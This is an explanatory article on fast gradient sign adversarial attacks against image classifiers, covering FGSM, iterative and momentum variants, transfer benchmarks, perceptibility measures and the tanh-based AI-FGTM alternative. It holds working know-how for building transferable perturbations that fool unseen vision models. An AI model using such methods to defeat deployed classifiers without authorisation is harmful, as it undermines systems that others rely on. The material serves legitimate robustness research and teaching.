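# Why sign-based gradient attacks trade stealth against transferability, and what has been proposed instead

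## How fast gradient sign attacks work and how they are judged

An adversarial image is a picture that someone has altered slightly so that an image classifier mislabels it. The alteration can be too small for a person to notice. Fast gradient sign attacks are a family of methods for making such images with little computation. They date from 2014, and many newer attacks still use their central step.

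A fast gradient sign attack uses the gradient of the classifier's loss. The loss is a number that grows as the classifier gives less probability to the correct label. The gradient has one entry for each pixel value in the image, and each entry gives how fast the loss rises as that pixel value rises. A colour image of 299 by 299 pixels has three values per pixel, so its gradient has 268,203 entries. The attack keeps only the sign of each entry and moves every pixel value by the same amount, up if its entry is positive and down if it is negative.

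An attacker who has the model's architecture and parameters can compute the gradient directly, which makes the attack a white-box attack. Usually the interesting target is a model that the attacker cannot open. The attacker then builds the image on some other model, the surrogate, and tries it on the unseen one, the victim. This is a transfer attack, and transferability is how often it works. Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition*, put the share of adversarial images that transfer at anything from a few percent to almost 100%, depending on the two models and the data. (Other attackers send the victim queries and learn from its answers. A pure transfer attack sends none.)

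Attacks also differ in what counts as success. An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong label, while a targeted attack must make it give a particular label chosen in advance, which is much harder.

### Why the sign

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) derived the use of the gradient's sign in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They started from the fact that a digital image typically stores each value in 8 bits and so discards anything finer than one level in 255. A sensible classifier should therefore ignore changes below that precision. They asked how much damage a change could do if no pixel value moved by more than a small fixed amount.

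Suppose the loss is linear around the image, so that adding a perturbation δ raises it by g·δ, where g is the gradient. That product is a sum of separate terms, g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ and so on. If no entry of δ may exceed α in size, each term can be maximised without regard to the rest: its largest possible value is α|gᵢ|, reached when δᵢ has the full size α and the same sign as gᵢ. Hence

$$\max_{|\delta_i|\le\alpha} g\cdot\delta \;=\; \alpha\sum_i |g_i|, \qquad \text{reached at } \delta=\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(g).$$

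For a toy image with three values, a gradient of (0.9, −0.1, 0.02) and α = 1, the sign step is (1, −1, 1), which raises the loss by 1.02. Scaling the gradient so its largest entry is 1 instead gives roughly (1, −0.11, 0.02), which raises the loss by 0.91. The sign step raises the loss more, but it moves the second and third values all the way to the limit for a combined gain of only 0.12.

In a real image those small contributions add up. If the gradient has n entries with average size m, the gain is αmn, so it grows with the number of pixel values while the largest single change stays the same. Goodfellow and colleagues used this to argue that linear behaviour in many dimensions is enough to produce adversarial examples. Their clearest example is logistic regression, a linear classifier for which the sign step is exactly the worst perturbation allowed. A model separating handwritten 3s from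 7s had an error rate of 1.6% on the clean digits and 99% after an attack that changed each pixel value by at most 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1.

For a deep network the linear picture is an approximation, and the method simply takes one step of the full permitted size:

$$x^{adv}=x+\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(x,y)\big).$$

This is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), where x is the original image, y is its true label, J is the loss, and ε is the perturbation budget, the most any pixel value may change.

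The sign of the gradient is optimal when the budget caps the change to each pixel separately, as the L∞ bound does. When the budget instead caps the perturbation's overall Euclidean length, the optimal change is the raw gradient scaled to that length, with its relative sizes intact. *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (Dong, Liao and colleagues, 2017) gives both versions. The derivation shows which small change most raises the loss of the model whose gradient is used, if that loss is linear. A transfer attack needs more than this because it has to work on a second model, which the derivation doesn't consider.

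### From one step to many

A real loss surface bends, and a single large step can overshoot. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, took many small sign steps instead, recomputing the gradient after each one:

$$x_{t+1}=\mathrm{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}\big\{x_t+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(x_t,y))\big\},\qquad x_0=x.$$

The method goes by the name of iterative FGSM, or I-FGSM, and also by that of the basic iterative method. The clipping step keeps every value inside both the budget and the legal range of a pixel:

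$$\mathrm{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}(x')=\min\{255,\;x+\epsilon,\;\max\{0,\;x-\epsilon,\;x'\}\}.$$

With a budget of 16, a pixel value that starts at 100 may end anywhere from 84 to 116, and one that starts at 250 may end anywhere from 234 to 255. The 2016 paper used steps of one level and took twenty of them at a budget of 16. Later work mostly sets the step size to the budget divided by the number of iterations. With ten iterations, each step is 1.6 levels, so a pixel value reaches the edge of its allowed range only if all ten steps go in the same direction. A targeted attack changes the plus sign in front of α to a minus and computes the loss for the label the attacker wants.

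Kurakin and colleagues point out in their competition report that using the gradient's sign at each iteration keeps the attack moving where the loss is nearly flat. Each step changes pixels by a small fixed amount however small the gradient is, whereas a step proportional to the gradient would stall.

Projected gradient descent, PGD, adds a random start. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, used it as a general-purpose attack for training and testing robust models. In the form given by *Torchattacks* (2020), a software library of attacks, it reads

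$$x_0=x+\mathcal{U}(-\epsilon,\epsilon),\qquad x_{t+1}=\Pi_{x,\epsilon}\big\{x_t+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(x_t,y))\big\},$$

where 𝒰 is uniform random noise and Π returns the image to the box of size ε, which is the same job that clipping does. Apart from its starting point PGD is I-FGSM. The name is a little unfortunate, since "projected gradient descent" is also the general term for a much wider class of optimisation methods, many of which use no sign at all.

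Mądry and colleagues also ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several small images. For each image, the final losses clustered tightly, but the perturbations pointed in directions close to 90° apart. On those datasets, at least, a great many perturbations in unrelated directions raise a surrogate's loss by about the same amount. The surrogate's loss alone therefore gives little reason to expect that the perturbation an attack finds will also work against a victim model.

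Plain iteration does in fact hurt transfer. Dong and colleagues found that the success rate of I-FGSM on other models fell gradually as the number of iterations rose from one to ten, and they put this down to overfitting: the image settles into a pocket of high loss peculiar to the surrogate. Their remedy, MI-FGSM, accumulates gradients over the iterations and takes the sign of the running total:

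$$g_{t+1}=\mu\,g_t+\frac{\nabla_x J(x_t,y)}{\lVert\nabla_x J(x_t,y)\rVert_1},\qquad x_{t+1}=\mathrm{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}\big\{x_t+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(g_{t+1})\big\}.$$

The total starts at zero. Dividing each gradient by the sum of its absolute entries puts gradients from different iterations on one scale, because their size varies a lot. The factor μ sets how much of the previous total to keep. Transfer peaked at about μ = 1, where the total is a plain sum of the normalised gradients so far.

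The table shows the original results alongside those of a recent benchmark from *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026). All figures are percentages of images the model misclassified. The last column averages the benchmark's figures for its twelve victims (seven ordinary networks and five defences), excluding the surrogate.

| Attack | Inception v3 (surrogate), Dong and colleagues | Inception v4 (victim), Dong and colleagues | ResNet-50 (surrogate), Wang and colleagues | Twelve victims, Wang and colleagues |
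|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 72.3 | 28.2 | 49.2 | 28.7 |
| I-FGSM | 100.0 | 22.8 | 99.6 | 21.7 |
| MI-FGSM | 100.0 | 48.8 | 99.9 | 33.1 |
| NI-FGSM | – | – | 100.0 | 35.0 |

The attacks rank in the same order in both sets of results, though the experiments were nearly a decade apart and used different surrogates. The iterative attack fools the surrogate almost every time but fools other models less often than the single-step attack does. Adding momentum raises its success on those other models above the single-step level.

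Momentum helps attacks transfer, but the reason is less certain. Dong and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between successive perturbations, which is 1 when two directions coincide and 0 when they are unrelated, and found it higher with momentum. They thought the steadier direction helps carry the image past regions peculiar to the surrogate. They also suggested that a steadier direction makes the total perturbation longer, and that the extra length may itself help transfer. If so, some of the gain from momentum comes from adding more noise to the image.

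Almost every later comparison includes three additions to this scheme. Nesterov look-ahead (NI) computes the gradient at the point where the accumulated momentum would move the image, instead of at the image's current position. Diverse inputs (DI), from *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity* (2018), randomly resizes and pads the image, with some probability, before each gradient computation, so the perturbation doesn't depend on one exact alignment of pixels. The translation-invariant method (TI) blurs the gradient with a Gaussian filter before taking its sign, which approximates averaging the gradient over many slightly shifted copies of the image.

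The additions combine freely. TI-DIM uses momentum, blurring and random resizing, and NI-TI-DIM adds the look-ahead. New attacks still build on these methods. *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* (2025) reviews FGSM, I-FGSM, PGD, MI-FGSM and NI-FGSM as the typical attacks of its kind, and the 2026 benchmark uses MI-FGSM as the default base attack in most of the other attack categories it tests.

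### The standard test

Most comparisons in this literature use a set-up derived from a competition that Google Brain organised alongside the NIPS 2017 machine-learning conference. Google Brain collected new photographs compatible with ImageNet, the large labelled collection on which most image classifiers train. A pretrained classifier proposed the labels and people checked them. Entrants received 1,000 images for development, and the organisers kept another 5,000 secret for final scoring. A set of 1,000 images has since become the usual test bed. Attacks may usually change each pixel value by up to 16 levels out of 255, the top of the competition's range of 4 to 16. Untargeted attacks usually run for about ten iterations, and targeted attacks for far more, with 300 in the benchmark of Wang and colleagues.

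*SCOOTER* (2025), which describes a framework for having people judge adversarial images, argues against using the test set because some of its photographs have watermarks or look edited even before an attack. This is a serious problem when testing whether viewers can spot the tampering, though it matters little when counting a model's errors.

The success rate is the share of adversarial images that the tested model gets wrong or, for a targeted attack, assigns to the chosen class. For N untargeted images it is

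$$\text{success rate}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}\big[f(x_i^{adv})\neq y_i\big],$$

where f is the tested model and the bracket counts 1 when its label is wrong and 0 otherwise. On a surrogate this measures white-box strength, on a victim it measures transferability.

The formula counts an image as a success for the attacker even if the victim would mislabel it without an attack. Dong and colleagues avoided this by picking 1,000 ImageNet images that all their models classified correctly. In the 2026 benchmark, one victim trained to resist attacks has an error rate of 40.0% under FGSM, 39.7% under I-FGSM and 40.6% under MI-FGSM, though the same attacks differ widely on ordinary networks. A plausible explanation is that this model mislabels most of the images counted as errors even without an attack. Differences between attacks on the same victim are therefore safer to interpret than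 the absolute rates.

Attacks also have to be compared at the same perturbation budget. In experiments by Dong and colleagues, the success rate on a victim model grew roughly linearly with the budget for every method they tried, so an attack can transfer better simply by adding more noise.

### Measuring what a viewer would see

The budget limits only the largest change to any single pixel value. Two perturbations can both stay within 16 levels even if one changes nearly every value by 16 and the other changes most values by 2. Researchers therefore report other measures as well.

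Mean perturbation is the average absolute change across all pixel values, measured on the 0–255 scale. One step of FGSM with a budget of 16 gives a mean perturbation close to 16, because every value with a nonzero gradient changes by the full 16 unless it reaches 0 or 255 first. The boundary ratio is the share of pixel values that end up changed by the full budget.

PSNR, the peak signal-to-noise ratio, compares the largest possible pixel value with the average squared change, on a logarithmic scale in decibels:

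$$\mathrm{PSNR}=10\log_{10}\frac{255^2}{\mathrm{MSE}},\qquad \mathrm{MSE}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(x_i^{adv}-x_i\big)^2.$$

A higher PSNR means the image is closer to the original, and halving every change adds about 6 decibels. PSNR is calculated from the squared changes, so a few large changes lower it more than many small ones with the same average size. A perturbation that moves every pixel value by 16 has a PSNR of 24.05 decibels, the lowest possible when no value may change by more than 16.

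Neither measure accounts for where in the picture the noise falls. The structural similarity index (SSIM) partly does this by comparing the two images' brightness, contrast and structure. It runs from −1 to 1, where 1 means the images are identical. Learned perceptual image patch similarity (LPIPS) passes both images through a neural network and measures how far apart their internal features are, so a lower score means the images are more similar. Guo, Qian and colleagues (2025) say in *Beyond Vulnerabilities*, a survey of adversarial attacks, that LPIPS agrees with human vision better than the older measures do. They add that no computed score always matches what people notice, which is why some researchers show the images to volunteers.

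The L∞ budget is a proxy for how visible a change is. Mądry and colleagues adopted it as a natural notion of a small change and called for fuller accounts of perceptual similarity, which later attacks based on perception and smoothness tried to supply. The best-known demonstration by Goodfellow and colleagues, which predates the 16-level budget, changed each value in an ImageNet photograph by about one level. In their 2016 paper, Kurakin and colleagues kept budgets to 16 levels or less, arguing that viewers perceive such changes as slight noise, if at all.

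Zou, Duan and colleagues (2020) objected in *Making Adversarial Examples More Transferable and Indistinguishable* that sign-based attacks stay within the formal bound and keep getting better at fooling unseen models, but produce images that a viewer can easily identify as altered. Their measurements of TI-DIM support this, though computed scores can't show directly what a viewer would notice. Images built on four surrogates at once fooled six defended models 82.0% of the time on average, with a mean perturbation of 10.46 levels out of a possible 16. Images built on Inception v3 alone had an SSIM of 0.78 and a PSNR of 26.81, less than 3 decibels above the worst score that the budget permits. Zou and colleagues blamed the sign function, which they said discards information in the gradient and inflates the noise.

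## What the sign operation does to the size and direction of a perturbation

Critics say the sign operation discards information and inflates the noise, and nobody in the dispute contests the arithmetic they start from. A computer typically stores each gradient entry as a 32-bit number, and the sign operation keeps one bit of it. *signSGD* (Bernstein, Wang and colleagues, 2018) studied the same operation as a way to reduce communication between machines training one network together, where dropping the other 31 bits was the reason to use it. In an attack, the operation changes both how far each pixel value moves and the direction of the whole perturbation.

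### How far a pixel value moves

If one pixel value has a gradient of 0.1 and another has a gradient of 0.000001, a sign step of 1.6 levels moves both by 1.6 levels. A step proportional to the gradient that moved the first value by 1.6 levels would move the second by 0.000016. Ten such steps would change the second value by far less than one level, the smallest change an 8-bit image can record. Real gradients contain entries this small, and *Staircase Sign Method for Boosting Adversarial Attacks* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) puts the smallest at about 10⁻⁹.

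Tao, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *The Power of Decaying Steps*, bring this out by writing the sign of an entry as the entry divided by its own size. The update for pixel value i becomes

$$x_{t+1,i}=x_{t,i}+\frac{\alpha}{|g_i|}\,g_i .$$

This is ordinary gradient ascent, except that every pixel value has its own step size, α/|gᵢ|, which grows as the gradient shrinks. With α = 1.6, the step size is 16 for the first pixel value above and 1.6 million for the second.

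The amount of wasted movement depends on how the sizes of the gradient's entries are distributed. If the entries follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, the smaller half contribute only 20% of the rise in loss that the linear approximation predicts for a sign step. With a Laplace distribution, which has more tiny entries and more very large ones, they contribute 15%. An attacker who left the smaller half unchanged would therefore halve the total change and lose a fifth of the effect or less, at least on the surrogate.

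After ten steps of 1.6 levels with no clipping, the total change in a pixel value depends only on how many steps went up and how many went down. If no gradient entry is exactly zero, the change has eleven possible values, 3.2 levels apart, from −16 to +16. Ten steps up give a change of 16, while seven up and three down give (7 − 3) × 1.6 = 6.4.

Now suppose the sign is random at every step, so that the gradient at this pixel value carries no consistent information at all. The ups and downs partly cancel, but rarely completely. The average distance from the start after ten random steps is

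$$10\times\binom{10}{5}\Big/2^{10}=2.46 \text{ steps},$$

and 2.46 × 1.6 = 3.9 levels. So the attack changes a pixel value by about a quarter of the budget, on average, for no reason. More and smaller steps reduce this: twenty steps of 0.8 bring it down to 2.8 levels.

At the other extreme, a value whose gradient keeps the same sign at every step reaches the edge of the budget, however small the gradient is. If the sign has only a 90% chance of pointing that way at each step, independently of the other steps, the value still reaches the edge in 35% of cases.

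Momentum makes the steps go in the same direction much more often, because a running total of gradients changes sign less often than the gradients it sums. Suppose a pixel value's normalised gradients over ten iterations are 5, −1, 1, −1, 1, −1, 1, −1, 1, −1, in some small unit. I-FGSM takes five steps up and five down, and the value ends where it began. With μ = 1, the running totals are 5, 4, 5, 4 and so on. They are all positive, so every step is up and the value ends 16 above where it began.

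The table gives the percentage of pixel values that would end up at each distance from the original under three simple assumptions, again without clipping. In the momentum column, the gradients themselves are independent from one iteration to the next and equally likely to be positive or negative.

| Final change, in levels | Random sign at each step | Sign agrees 90% of the time | Random gradients, momentum with μ = 1 |
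|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24.6 | 0.1 | 6.1 |
| 3.2 | 41.0 | 1.1 | 12.3 |
| 6.4 | 23.4 | 5.7 | 13.1 |
| 9.6 | 8.8 | 19.4 | 14.7 |
| 12.8 | 2.0 | 38.7 | 18.5 |
| 16 | 0.2 | 34.9 | 35.2 |
| Mean change | 3.9 | 12.8 | 10.7 |

With momentum, pure noise sends about as many values to the edge as a gradient whose sign agrees 90% of the time does without momentum. Zou and colleagues measured a mean perturbation of 10.46 levels for TI-DIM, which uses momentum, close to the 10.7 in the last column. TI-DIM's gradients may still be consistent, but a perturbation of this size isn't evidence that they are, because the update rule can produce it from almost any gradient.

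Larger steps bring values to the boundary faster. With steps of 4 levels, four in a row in the same direction are enough to reach it, and clipping then holds the value there until the sign changes. With a step of twice the budget, every value lands on the boundary at every iteration. Because the boundary ratio depends on step size, ratios from different papers should be compared with care. *Rethinking PGD Attack* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports a ratio of 86.9% after seven PGD steps, but every step size tested was larger than one-seventh of the budget.

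### Where the perturbation points

An image with D pixel values is a point in D-dimensional space, and the gradient and the perturbation are directions in that space. In *Fast Gradient Non-sign Methods*, Cheng, Song and colleagues (2021) use the angle θ between the gradient g and sign(g) to measure how far the sign operation turns the step.

The cosine of that angle is the product g·sign(g) divided by the lengths of the two vectors. Each entry multiplied by its own sign is its absolute value, so the product is the sum of absolute entries, ‖g‖₁. The sign vector has D entries of size 1, so its length is √D. Hence

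$$\cos\theta=\frac{g\cdot\mathrm{sign}(g)}{\lVert g\rVert_2\,\lVert \mathrm{sign}(g)\rVert_2}=\frac{\lVert g\rVert_1}{\sqrt{D}\,\lVert g\rVert_2}.$$

(If some entries are exactly zero, the corresponding input values do not change, and the number of nonzero entries replaces D under the root.) Dividing the numerator and denominator by D shows that the cosine is the average size of the entries divided by their root-mean-square size. These are equal only if all entries have the same size, in which case taking the sign does not change the direction. Otherwise, the root-mean-square is larger than the average, and the cosine is below 1.

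For the toy gradient (0.9, −0.1, 0.02) from the derivation of the sign step, the cosine between the gradient and its sign is 1.02 / (1.732 × 0.906) = 0.65, an angle of 49°. In a two-pixel example from Cheng and colleagues, taking the sign turns a gradient of (0.5, 0.1) by 33.7°. *Sampling-based Fast Gradient Rescaling Method for Highly Transferable Adversarial Attacks* (2023) gives an example in which a gradient of (0.8, 10⁻⁸) becomes (1, 1), which is about 45° away and close to the maximum possible in two dimensions.

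With hundreds of thousands of dimensions, the angle between a gradient and its sign vector depends only on the distribution of the gradient entries' sizes. The cosine of this angle is the average size divided by the root-mean-square. For Gaussian entries with standard deviation σ, these are σ√(2/π) and σ, so the cosine is √(2/π) ≈ 0.80 and the angle is about 37°. For Laplace entries with scale b, they are b and b√2, so the cosine is 1/√2 ≈ 0.71 and the angle is 45°.

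The cosine between the gradient and its sign falls as the gradient concentrates in fewer pixels. If a share s of the entries have equal size and the rest are negligible but not zero, the cosine is √s, which is 0.32 for a tenth of the entries and 0.10 for a hundredth. The minimum is 1/√D, where D is the number of entries, or about 0.002 for a 299 by 299 pixel colour image. Zhang and colleagues measured an average of 0.64 on real gradients, which suggests that the entry sizes are somewhat more uneven than in a Laplace distribution.

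Whether 0.64 or 0.80 is a bad cosine depends on what one compares it with. Two directions chosen at random in so many dimensions would typically have a cosine within a few thousandths of zero, so a sign step still points broadly the same way as the gradient. But there is a cost. Cheng and colleagues expand the loss to first order and find that each step raises it by

$$\lVert\delta\rVert_2\,\lVert g\rVert_2\cos\theta,$$

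the length of the step times the length of the gradient times the cosine between them. At a given length, then, a sign step on a Gaussian gradient gets 80% of the rise that a step along the raw gradient would get.

The sign step is still the best one under a cap on each pixel value, because a raw-gradient step of the same length has to change some pixels much more. If the gradient has 268,203 Gaussian entries, the largest is typically about 4.7 times the root-mean-square, so a raw-gradient step as long as a sign step of 16 levels would change one pixel value by about 75 levels. When scaled down so that its largest change is 16 levels, the raw-gradient step raises the loss by only about a quarter as much as the sign step does. The cap is less restrictive at first in an iterative attack. With α = 1.6, the largest change in the first raw-gradient step is about 7.5 levels, which is within the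 budget, and clipping begins only as the changes accumulate.

Repeated steps also soften the loss of information. The sign removes the relative sizes from each step, but the sum of ten sign steps is not uniform, as the eleven positions show. Large entries tend to end further out than small ones if the gradient fluctuates from one iteration to the next, because a fluctuation seldom reverses the sign of a large entry. Bernstein and colleagues use a bound of exactly this kind in their analysis of training. For a noisy estimate of a gradient entry with true size |gᵢ| and noise of standard deviation σᵢ,

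$$\Pr[\text{wrong sign}]\le \frac{\sigma_i}{|g_i|}.$$

A gradient entry ten times larger than its noise has the wrong sign at most 10% of the time. If the same held across the iterations of an attack, the corresponding input value would move at least 12.8 levels on average, against 3.9 if the entry were all noise. The final perturbation therefore contains some information about size, but compressed to a range of about four to one, whereas the gradient's entries can differ by a factor of many millions. This information also reflects an entry's size relative to its noise, so a small, steady entry counts as much as a large, steady one.

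Bernstein and colleagues call the square of the cosine, ‖g‖₁²/(D‖g‖₂²), the density of the gradient, and argue that sign steps suit problems where the gradient is dense. They give a case in which the sign does better than the raw gradient because most entries are informative but a few are extremely noisy. The noisy entries dominate a raw-gradient step, while the sign reduces them to the same size as the rest. A low cosine is therefore harmful only if the sizes the sign removes were worth keeping. Their measurements on networks in training found dense gradients, but these were gradients over a network's parameters, and gradients over the pixels of an image may not be dense.

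### What blurring and normalising remove

In the stronger attacks, the sign is the last of several operations on the gradient. TI-MI-FGSM, for example, combines momentum with translation-invariant blurring, and normalises the gradient before taking the sign. The blur, the normalisation and the sign degrade the gradient in different ways, and Zou and colleagues say that together they "severely damage the gradient information".

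Normalisation changes the gradient the least, because MI-FGSM divides every entry by the same number, the sum of the entries' absolute values. This preserves the gradient's direction and the relative sizes of its entries within that iteration, but removes the difference in overall strength between iterations. Suppose the sum is 1,000 in the first iteration and 10 in the second, and the entry for one pixel value is +2 and then −0.05. Without normalisation, the two entries add up to +1.95, and the pixel value moves up at the second step. With normalisation, they become +0.002 and −0.005, which add up to −0.003, so the value moves down.

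Blurring the gradient replaces each entry with a weighted average of its neighbours, over a square of 15 by 15 pixels in the usual TI-DIM settings. This removes fine detail, including the signs of individual entries. For example, if a row of gradient entries repeats 3, −1, −1 and the blur is simplified to an equal-weight average of three adjacent entries, every average is ⅓. Every sign is then positive, so a sign step moves two values in three against their own gradient. For each group of three, this step raises the surrogate's loss by 1 unit per level of movement, compared with 5 without the blur. Zou and colleagues nonetheless cite earlier evidence that wide blurs improve transfer, so losing information about the surrogate's loss can help transfer.

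Blurring the gradient makes neighbouring entries nearly equal, so the values rise and fall gradually. Taking the sign removes this gradation. For example, a stretch of blurred gradient with values 0.01, 0.5, 0.9, 0.5, 0.01 becomes 1, 1, 1, 1, 1. The sign can change only where the blurred gradient crosses zero, so between crossings every pixel value in a colour channel moves by the full step in the same direction. This produces a patch of uniform strength with an abrupt edge. Over ten iterations the edges shift a little and leave some intermediate values along them, but the pixel values inside a patch that persists all move together to the maximum allowed perturbation.

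### Three complaints in one

Guo and colleagues summarise the critics' case as the loss of the gradient's amplitude information, and many papers use similar wording. It can refer to any of three complaints:

- The perturbation contains too much change in total.
- It points away from the gradient.
- It is equally strong everywhere, so the attacker can't put less of it where a viewer would notice.

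Zou et al. emphasize the first of these problems, while Cheng et al. and Zhang et al. emphasize the second. Fixing one doesn't necessarily help with the others, as an image with four pixel values shows. Two of the values are in clear sky and two are in grass, where noise is harder to see. The gradient is (3, 1) in both regions. The loss column assumes that the loss is linear.

| Perturbation (sky; grass) | Mean change | Euclidean length | Cosine with the gradient | Rise in loss | Share of change in the sky |
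|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign step (8, 8; 8, 8) | 8.0 | 16.0 | 0.89 | 64 | 50% |
| Half-size sign step (4, 4; 4, 4) | 4.0 | 8.0 | 0.89 | 32 | 50% |
| Raw gradient, same length (10.7, 3.6; 10.7, 3.6) | 7.2 | 16.0 | 1.00 | 72 | 50% |
| Sign step in the grass only (0, 0; 8, 8) | 4.0 | 11.3 | 0.63 | 32 | 0% |

Halving the step size halves the perturbation without changing its direction. A step of the same length along the raw gradient corrects the direction completely, but the squared change, and therefore the PSNR, stays the same. Keeping the perturbation out of the sky moves its direction further from the gradient than the plain sign step did.

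The third complaint is about where the noise falls, which the boundary ratio, the cosine, the mean perturbation and the PSNR do not measure. Swapping the sky pixels with the grass pixels, along with their gradients and perturbations, would leave all four unchanged. An attack can therefore improve on all four and still put its strongest noise in a clear sky.

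## First view: the sign makes perturbations larger than they need to be

An attack can avoid giving full-size steps to tiny gradient entries by using a smoother function than the sign. Zou and colleagues proposed this in 2020, in the paper they later published at AAAI 2022. They objected that the sign discards gradient information and inflates the noise, so they wanted a function that treats large values as the sign does but leaves small values roughly unchanged.

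The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, has this shape. Near zero, tanh(z) is almost equal to z, so tanh(0.1) is 0.0997. Further from zero, it levels off towards 1 or −1. For example, tanh(1) is 0.76 and tanh(3) is 0.995.

### AI-FGTM step by step

Their attack, the Adam Iterative Fast Gradient Tanh Method (AI-FGTM), replaces the sign with tanh and momentum with a version of Adam, an optimiser commonly used to train neural networks. It also increases the step size over the iterations, and in the combined attacks it uses a smaller blur.

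Adam keeps two running records for each entry of the gradient. The first moment, m, accumulates the gradient, and the second moment, v, accumulates its square. Dividing m by √v puts large and small entries on one scale. In AI-FGTM, both records start at zero and each iteration updates them with the current gradient g:

$$m_{t+1}=m_t+\mu_1 g_t,\qquad v_{t+1}=v_t+\mu_2 g_t^2.$$

The image then moves by

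$$x_{t+1}=\mathrm{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}\Big\{x_t+\alpha_t\tanh\Big(\lambda\,\frac{m_{t+1}}{\sqrt{v_{t+1}}+\delta}\Big)\Big\},$$

where δ is a tiny constant, 10⁻⁸, that prevents division by zero. Zou and colleagues settled on μ₁ = 1.5, μ₂ = 1.9 and λ = 1.3. Ordinary Adam lets old gradients fade from both records, but these are plain sums that forget nothing. The second moment is therefore closer to that of AdaGrad, an older optimiser that also adds up all past squares.

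The step size follows

$$\alpha_t=\epsilon\,\frac{w_t}{\sum_{s=0}^{T-1} w_s},\qquad w_t=\frac{1-\beta_1^{\,t+1}}{\sqrt{1-\beta_2^{\,t+1}}},$$

with β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.99. This is the correction that Adam applies to its early steps, turned upside down so that it rises. With ten iterations and a budget of 16, the step grows from 0.9 levels to 1.9, and the ten steps add up to 16.

Zou and colleagues justified the smaller early steps with histograms of the accumulated gradient. In the first three iterations many values lay between −0.5 and 0.5, and later on more of them passed 1 or −1. A constant step combined with the sign would move all those small early values by the full amount. (The opposite schedule also has its defenders: Tao and colleagues argue for steps that shrink.)

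AI-FGTM applies the blur before computing the two moments, and reduces its size from TI-DIM's 15 by 15 pixels to 9 by 9. The reasoning was that a wide blur destroys gradient information, and that this loss matters more when the rest of the attack preserves that information.

The changes take almost no extra computation. Making 1,000 images on four surrogates at once took 763 seconds on one graphics card, compared with 768 for TI-DIM.

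### What tanh receives

The formula doesn't quite do what its motivation suggests. The derivation that follows needs only Zou and colleagues' update rule and settings, though they do not give it themselves.

Because neither record forgets anything, m is μ₁ times the sum of a pixel value's gradients so far, and v is μ₂ times the sum of their squares. Leaving out δ, the quantity inside tanh is

$$\lambda\,\frac{m}{\sqrt v}=\frac{\lambda\mu_1}{\sqrt{\mu_2}}\cdot\frac{\sum_s g_s}{\sqrt{\sum_s g_s^2}}=1.415\cdot\frac{\sum_s g_s}{\sqrt{\sum_s g_s^2}}.$$

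At the first iteration, each sum contains only one gradient, so the fraction is g/|g|, which is the sign. The ratio m/√v is 1.09 in size for every nonzero gradient, and tanh returns 0.89 for each. With a first step of 0.905 levels, the update is still a sign step, but a shorter one that moves every pixel value by 0.80 levels, whether its gradient is 0.1 or 0.000001.

The constant δ sharply lowers the factor only for extremely small gradients. An entry of 10⁻⁹ gets a factor of 0.17 instead of 0.89, while an entry of 10⁻⁷ gets 0.87. Zhang and colleagues put the smallest entries in real gradients at about 10⁻⁹, so this reduction does occur in practice, but only for the very smallest entries.

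*Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* shows why the sign makes perturbations larger than they need to be. A sign attack divides each gradient entry by its current absolute value. If it instead divides by the root-mean-square of the entry's values so far, it becomes AdaGrad. The two methods are the same at the first iteration because there are no earlier values to average.

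After the first iteration, AI-FGTM starts to treat pixel values differently. If a gradient stays the same between iterations, m/√v grows as 1.09√t, and tanh reaches 0.96 by the second step. If a gradient keeps its size but alternates in sign, its sum returns to zero every second iteration, so the ratio is zero at even steps and 1.09/√t at odd ones.

Multiplying all of a pixel value's gradients by a thousand leaves the ratio unchanged. How much AI-FGTM changes a pixel value therefore depends on how consistent its gradients are over the iterations, and hardly at all on how large they are compared with those of other pixels. The table gives the final change, in levels, for four gradient histories over ten iterations. The figures are calculated with μ = 1 for MI-FGSM and with the total size of the gradient held constant, so that MI-FGSM's normalisation has no effect.

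| Gradient history at one pixel value | I-FGSM | MI-FGSM | AI-FGTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 every time, or +0.001 every time | 16.0 | 16.0 | 15.8 |
| +1 five times, then −1 five times | 0 | 14.4 | 12.2 |
| +5, then −1 and +1 in turn | 0 | 16.0 | 13.1 |
| +1 and −1 in turn | 0 | 8.0 | 4.4 |

AI-FGTM moves all four values less than MI-FGSM, and the difference is greatest where the gradient is least consistent. When the gradient is pure Gaussian noise, later steps average about two-thirds of the full length. These shorter steps would reduce the movement that momentum produces from noise, though I-FGSM, which has no momentum, moves the values with inconsistent gradients even less.

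### Which change does what

Zou and colleagues tested the changes in an ablation, which adds the parts of a method separately or in stages. They started from TI-DIM and measured success against six defended models. The first and last success rates, 82.0% and 88.0%, match their averages for images built on four surrogates at once.

| Version of TI-DIM | Success rate (%) | Mean perturbation (levels) |
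|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 82.0 | 10.46 |
| tanh | 82.4 | 9.14 |
| Adam | 83.6 | 9.20 |
| tanh and Adam | 83.1 | 7.86 |
| tanh, Adam and smaller blur | 86.5 | 7.82 |
| tanh, Adam, smaller blur and rising step | 88.0 | 8.11 |

The complete method raises the success rate by 6.0 points. The smaller blur contributes 3.4 points and the rising step 1.5, together about four-fifths of the gain. Tanh alone raises the success rate by 0.4 points, and adding it to Adam lowers it by 0.5. With 1,000 images, a success rate of 82% on a single model has a standard error of about 1.2 points. Averaging over six models and using the same images in every row reduces the error, but differences this small are still weak evidence.

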